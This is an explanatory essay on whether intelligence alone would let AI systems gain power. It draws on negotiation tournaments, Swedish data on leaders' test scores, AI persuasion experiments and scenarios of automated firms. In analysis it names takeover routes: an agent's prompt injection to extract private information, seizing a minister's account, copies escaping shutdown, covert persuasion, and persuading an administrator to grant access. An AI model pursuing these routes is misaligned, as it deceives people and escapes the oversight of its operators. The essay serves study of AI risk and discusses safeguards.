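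The models could identify what the other side wanted, but they didn't use this advantage to get a better deal. Observers could easily overestimate such a negotiator because it can explain exactly what the other side wants. In Chicken, by contrast, information hurts a driver because the other driver knows that the first driver has it and exploits that.

### Warmth and dominance

The largest experiment varied the agents' instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a tournament at MIT in which people competed to write the best prompt for an AI negotiator. Liang and Xu count 286 participants, whose agents held 182,812 negotiations. The subjects included job contracts and leases, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026).

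The researchers scored the agents for warmth and dominance. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better results. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, warm agents reached agreement more often and were better at finding deals that benefited both sides, while dominant agents were better at claiming value for themselves. Both qualities can improve an agent's results. For example, an agent that closes 90% of its deals and gets half of the gain from each would average 45% of what is available, while a tougher agent that gets 60% but closes only 70% would average 42%.

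Instructions mattered less in Anthropic's markets. In Project Deal, sellers who asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more for their goods, but nearly all of that difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel in which employees' agents traded books. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. Instructions may have mattered more in the tournament because people there were competing to find effective prompts, whereas most employees probably spent little thought on theirs.

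凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough did slightly better in the book market. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted a book their owner wanted less so that everyone would get one. This was a poor result for the owner, but it doesn't show that the agents were bad at bargaining, because they achieved something else they were trying to do. Comparisons between companies' models have the same ambiguity. When Qwen3-Max concedes most of the profit, it may lack skill, or its training may have made it more accommodating.

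### How far these results extend

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the difference between a good model and a somewhat weaker one changed the split by at most 17 points, about half as much as a large difference in patience did. These gaps in capability are tiny compared with the one in the argument about superintelligence, which is more like the gap between people and chimpanzees. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 belong to the same generation of Claude models, and both can follow a negotiation, write a persuasive message and refuse an unacceptable price.

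A much more capable negotiator might not get much more out of the same negotiation. The best models in Zhang and colleagues' simulation already won about three-quarters of what an ideal strategy would have won. Even a superintelligence could have improved on their results by only about a third, because the simulated seller would never have sold below its minimum price. In Rubinstein's model, more intelligence also stops helping once both players are perfectly rational, because only patience and the order of moves then affect the split.

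But these experiments fix each side's position before the bargaining starts. Outside them, a capable agent can try to improve its position by finding another supplier, building up savings so that it can wait, or making its opponent's alternatives worse. It can also attack the other negotiator directly. 凤凰网 reports that in one of the tournament's negotiations, an agent tried to get the other to reveal private information through prompt injection, which means putting instructions into a message in the hope that the AI reading it will obey them. A seller that learns the most a buyer will pay this way can charge almost that much, however patient the buyer is.

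Nobody has yet measured how much a lead in capability helps an agent get a better bargaining position, which is likely to matter more in a conflict over resources than skill at haggling. A company whose AI system can find ten alternative sources of electricity hardly needs to bargain well with any one of them. People can respond by using strong models of their own, as half the participants in Project Deal's mixed markets did on average. But they have to realize that they need one, and the employees with the weaker model, Haiku, gave their deals the same fairness ratings as everyone else.

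## Groups, institutions and trust as sources of power

The agents in Anthropic's office market could buy a snowboard only because Anthropic had given each employee $100 to spend and the seller brought the snowboard in afterward. Most power similarly depends on other people. When a president orders a flood barrier, officials release the money, engineers draw the plans and landowners give up their land because they accept that the president has the right to decide. Patel thinks such authority explains far more power than clever scheming does. He suspects that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning.

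Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds money, allies, social standing and visible trustworthiness to the list of things that help an agent gain power. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Grace separates two claims. The first is that if Charlotte controls more than David today, she may control an even larger share tomorrow. The second is that Charlotte will pull ahead even if intelligence is her only advantage and David has more of everything else. The argument that a smarter AI would defeat humanity depends on the second claim, and Grace knows of no good reason to believe it.

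Authority also differs from skill because it depends on what people expect of each other. Suppose a ministry has 100 officials, and each will carry out an order only if they expect at least 60 colleagues to do the same. Officials carry out the minister's orders because they expect their colleagues to. A brilliant junior official could issue better orders, but nobody would follow them without expecting enough colleagues to do so too. The minister's authority can also collapse quickly, because once half the officials stop obeying, the rest have no reason to continue. An intelligent agent might therefore gain more by taking over a position that people already obey, for instance by sending orders from the minister's account, than by trying to build its own authority.

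### The test scores of people in power

If thinking ability were the main source of power, powerful people should score exceptionally well on tests of it. Sweden has unusually good data because its army tested nearly every young man for decades. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. The written test covered problem solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical ability. Psychologists then interviewed the men who scored at least 5 out of 9 and graded their leadership potential. The table gives scores for 2011, along with Barak and Edelman's conversion of the cognitive scores into standard deviations above the average man.

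| Group | Cognitive score (1–9) | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score (1–9) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
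| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |

People who run large organizations are clearly more able than average, but less able than doctors. They do better on the leadership score, which measures traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. Academic economists have the opposite profile. The ranking is approximate, since members of parliament averaged 0.84 standard deviations above the mean when Dal Bó and colleagues combined six election years, about the same as the chief executives in the table.

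Ability does seem to help people rise. Average ability scores increase at every step from unsuccessful council candidates to elected councilors, mayors and members of parliament. The gap in scores between elected politicians and their brothers is 70% as large as the gap between the politicians and the population, so family background explains only a small part of the politicians' advantage.

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leading a company or country, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. They doubt that firms are simply overlooking smarter candidates, given how much they pay their chief executives. But very few people score that high, so most leaders would come from lower down even if high scores were a great help. If chief executives' scores follow a bell curve as wide as everyone else's but centered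 0.85 standard deviations higher, then

Chance of becoming a chief executive, relative to the average man = exp(0.85 × *x*)

where *x* is a man's score in standard deviations above the mean. A man at 2 would be about 5.5 times as likely as the average man to run a large firm, and a man at 3 nearly 13 times as likely. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the army gave its top grade to everyone above 1.75. The scores are therefore good evidence that intelligence helps, and equally good evidence that it doesn't decide the matter, since most men who score 2 or 3 never run a large firm.

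Studies disagree about how ability relates to income among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used the same kind of Swedish test for 59,000 men and found that ability rises strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levels off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) attributes such high incomes largely to luck and social background, but notes that the data cover only men, only Sweden and only cognitive skills. A later analysis, *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, instead finds that the link between ability and earnings becomes steeper near the top. So it isn't safe to conclude that extra intelligence stops raising pay above some income.

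### Why small gaps reveal little about large ones

All these studies compare people with other people. If differences in ability explain little about who has power today, that may be because people differ much more in wealth than in ability. In the contest success function, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its resources. Suppose the most effective person gets ten times as much out of each dollar as the least effective, while the richest has a million times as much money as the poorest. Ranking people by strength would then give much the same order as ranking them by wealth. But an agent a hundred million times as effective as the least effective person would rank first even with the smallest fortune.

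The Swedish scores therefore can't rule out that a superintelligence would overcome a shortage of money and allies, but they don't support it either, because they don't show whether any agent could be a hundred million times as effective at running a country. An advantage that large seems possible in finding software flaws, but much less likely in winning an army's loyalty.

Grace doubts that people are so alike. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while estimates of the distance between an amateur and random play range from 400 to 2,800 points. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, about forty years later. If the whole human range were a tiny part of the scale, they should have crossed it much faster. Grace's chess estimates are partly guesses from a question-and-answer website, but the dates are well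 documented. Comparisons among people are therefore more informative than they would be if people were nearly identical, at least about systems slightly more capable than the best humans.

### What made humans stronger than chimpanzees

The usual example of a larger gap in intelligence is between people and chimpanzees. It shows that one species can dominate another without being stronger or faster, but the two species differ in more than individual intelligence. Grace imagines a Stone Age genius called Alice and an ordinary present-day American called Bob. Alice might spend most of the day fetching water, while Bob can order drinks made on other continents. Bob's advantage comes from thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and from the banks, phones and shipping companies that let him use those discoveries. Grace says that without any of this, an individual human's intelligence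 would produce roughly a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes.

History supports this view, because people's power has grown enormously while their biology, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted, has hardly changed. Barak and Edelman estimate that the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output and a trillion-fold increase in the distances people can measure. In their example, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more knowledge to build on, not because he was smarter. They think humans' ability to pass on knowledge may matter more than the gap in intelligence between one human and one chimpanzee. The best-known book on this idea is Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*.

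But culture, unlike money, depends on intelligence. Learning a language, copying a complicated technique and seeing why it works are all mental abilities, and a species without them can't accumulate much knowledge. Chimpanzees, for example, couldn't use a library. Comparing humans with chimpanzees suggests that a certain level of intelligence made culture possible and that culture then produced most of humans' power. The comparison would support the argument about AI more directly if a new kind of mind could cross another such threshold, but nobody knows whether one exists.

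Unlike Alice, an AI system can start by learning from most of what people have written. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people both at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating with each other. But they may miss what people learn only by working alongside others. A factory's owner, for example, benefits from its builders' know-how even if nobody wrote it down. A larger difficulty is getting permission to take part in society. Bob can use a bank because the bank will open an account for him, and he gets much more out of his society if he has a job, a vote and people who listen to him. An AI system that nobody will hire, pay or obey may be unable to make a simple purchase, even if it knows everything Bob knows.

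Grace also concludes that if most technology comes from society as a whole, someone twice as clever as everyone else doesn't get technology that is twice as good, only a larger share of what everyone can buy. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians, working on it. This is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system would invent weapons no country has, but the argument is less convincing for very capable systems. Grace also notes that some achievements depend on the best individual rather than on total effort. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty 9, society can't solve one of difficulty 10, however many mathematicians it has, and a system only slightly better than the best of them would surpass them all.

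### National averages

Patel cites the economist Garett Jones's claim that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with its prosperity. The proposed reason is that intelligence benefits other people. In a country with higher average scores, people would save more, cooperate more and build things no individual could. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

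The data behind this claim are weak. Much of the research relies on figures that the psychologist Richard Lynn compiled. Critics object that some of these figures come from small or unrepresentative samples and that Lynn estimated others from the scores of neighboring countries. Schooling and health also affect test scores, and prosperity improves both, so wealth may raise scores instead of the other way around.

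Even if the figures were perfect, a strong national correlation wouldn't establish that people benefit from each other's intelligence. If each person's income were just the sum of ability and luck, and luck accounted for 90% of the differences between people, the correlation between ability and income would be about 0.32. Luck would cancel out in the average of millions of citizens, so if countries differed in average ability, the correlation between countries would be almost perfect, even though nobody benefited from anyone else's intelligence. Trevithick's story supports Patel's view better, because it shows how the gains from an invention can go to people other than the inventor.

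### An AI system that is a group by itself

If groups are what win, a single AI system might still win by becoming one. Its operators, or the system itself, can copy it onto as many chips as are available. The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Training takes far more computation than use, so

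Number of copies = operations used in training / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

If training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ per second, the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. On this argument, the copies would be dangerous in the way a large hostile country is, even if they were no smarter than people. One of Patel's readers added that they could share memories and communicate far more easily than people can.

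This is a strong reply to the idea that an AI system would be as isolated as Alice. It also changes the argument, because the advantage now comes from the number of copies, and running them costs money. The 300 million copies need chips and electricity that belong to someone, and a company that discovers what they are doing can switch them off unless they have somewhere else to run. Copies also share the same mistakes. Playing against itself did not expose KataGo's weakness with loops, and 300 million copies would presumably have missed it too. Being numerous also doesn't make others obey you. For example, a large group of people without legal rights can do a great deal of work without owning any of it.

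Grace argues that the size of the threat depends on how much AI capability there is in total. Systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. Only the thinking that goes into gaining power for the AI counts. If AI does half of the world's thinking, but 99.9% of that goes into designing products and answering customers, at most one two-thousandth of the world's thinking is left for gaining power. But people spend little of their own effort watching AI systems, so even a small share could be more than they can handle.

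The copies also might not need to take anything, because people may give them authority. A bank that lets an AI system approve loans gives it the bank's own power over thousands of businesses. Grace expected distrust to slow this. Employers can't verify what an AI system values, so they have a reason to prefer a person who does the job equally well. That reason weakens as the system outperforms people by more. The bank can in principle take the power back at any time, but this will be hard if it has dismissed everyone who knows how to assess a loan.

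### How well AI persuades people

An AI system that lacks authority might also persuade people to give it some. In 2022 Barak and Edelman were skeptical about this "social manipulation". They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. Early tests didn't contradict them. *This House Debates AI* reports that Llama 3.1, one of Meta's models, won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Researchers had also claimed that language models were no more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. But by March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le had found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

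In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested leading models against the best human persuaders they could recruit. Members of the British public rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. They didn't know which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The debaters chose which policies everyone would argue about, and the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about something unrelated to politics.

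| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in rating (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
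| 43 of the same debaters | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. No individual persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average. In a separate study, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers from a firm that used to run campaigns for the charity raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

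The AI's lead came largely from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and as slowly as the debaters' own, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were largely unable to tell when their partner's claims were false, so a persuader that invents facts may lose little by it. On this evidence, the AI argued about as well as a world-class debater and wrote far faster, which is a real advantage in a text chat but a much smaller one in a committee meeting.

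Most of the effect also faded. When the team asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In these studies, the researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a partner instructed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built an assistant with web search and other standard features, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states spent a month getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up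 naturally. Two other groups used the normal assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income, a subject that fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The assistant still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered an argument about it. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard more arguments but didn't change their minds more, so rarity doesn't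 fully explain the result. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than sustained discussion does. Although the attempt was cautious, users found the assistant slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content. A company that trained its model to persuade, or was less subtle, could have a larger effect, but outsiders could also detect the persuasion more easily by sending the chatbot the same questions over time.

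Taken together, the two experiments contradict Barak and Edelman's skepticism about ability but support a version of it about power. AI already out-argues the best people at text persuasion, contrary to what the comparison with dogs and toddlers suggests. Adults in a conversation, unlike dogs, respond to reasons and facts, and a faster supply of them has an effect. But the average effect on a population depends on how many people the persuader reaches:

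Average change = share of people reached × change per conversation × share of the change that lasts

If a campaign got 5% of voters into a 14-minute conversation that moved each of them by 13 points, the average change across all voters would be 0.65 points. Ten months later, with about 15% of the effect left, it would be 0.1 points. That could decide a very close election if the other side didn't have a similar system.

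Some goals require persuading only a few people. To gain more access to a company's network, an AI system would need to persuade one administrator. That administrator may talk with it every day, and the decision to grant access takes effect before the persuasion wears off. Neither experiment covers this case. The participants had no responsibility for the policies and nothing to lose by changing a rating, whereas an administrator who gives away access could lose a job. Requiring a second person's approval helps, because the system then has to persuade two people, who can compare what it told them.

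### Automated firms

Patel expects AI to gain power through business rather than through one system outthinking everyone. Firms run by AI systems would make better products at lower cost and take customers from firms run by people. This scenario fits the evidence about groups better than the idea of a single dominant system does. An automated firm starts with a bank account, contracts and the protection of the courts, so it has the recognition an escaped AI system would lack.

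One of Patel's readers objected that outcompeting and outthinking are much the same, since Amazon beats its rivals largely by thinking hard, as an organization, about its supply chain. That is partly right, but the way a side wins still affects what the losers have left. The losing side in a war over resources would have less than it started with, while people who lose share in a growing economy can still get richer. Suppose automated firms start with 1% of the economy and grow by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. After about 20 years, the automated firms will make up half of the economy, but everyone else will be about 80% richer than at the start, despite their smaller share.

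The example assumes that the two sectors don't need the same inputs. If automated firms bid for the same land and electricity that people need, they can raise prices beyond what people can afford, as Mohseni's comparison with horses suggests. People could then lose resources without anyone breaking a law or making a threat.

Ownership matters just as much, because, as Grace points out, an AI system's earnings normally go to its owner. If pension funds own the automated firms, retired teachers may get richer as the firms win, even though no person in the firm makes decisions. If a handful of founders own them, power passes from most people to a few. The result resembles an AI winning a contest with humanity only if the systems themselves come to control the profits.

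Grace also observes that the argument about AI seems to imply that corporations will wipe us out too, which most people don't believe. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, do things that no individual can, and seek influence. A defender of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and executives have to live in the world the company creates. An automated firm would lack these safeguards. Governments could still tax it, fine it or break it up, which makes this route to power slower and more visible than a sudden takeover. But they could do so only while officials, judges and police carried out such decisions. If governments automate those jobs too, whether the firm obeys the law will depend on how other AI systems behave.
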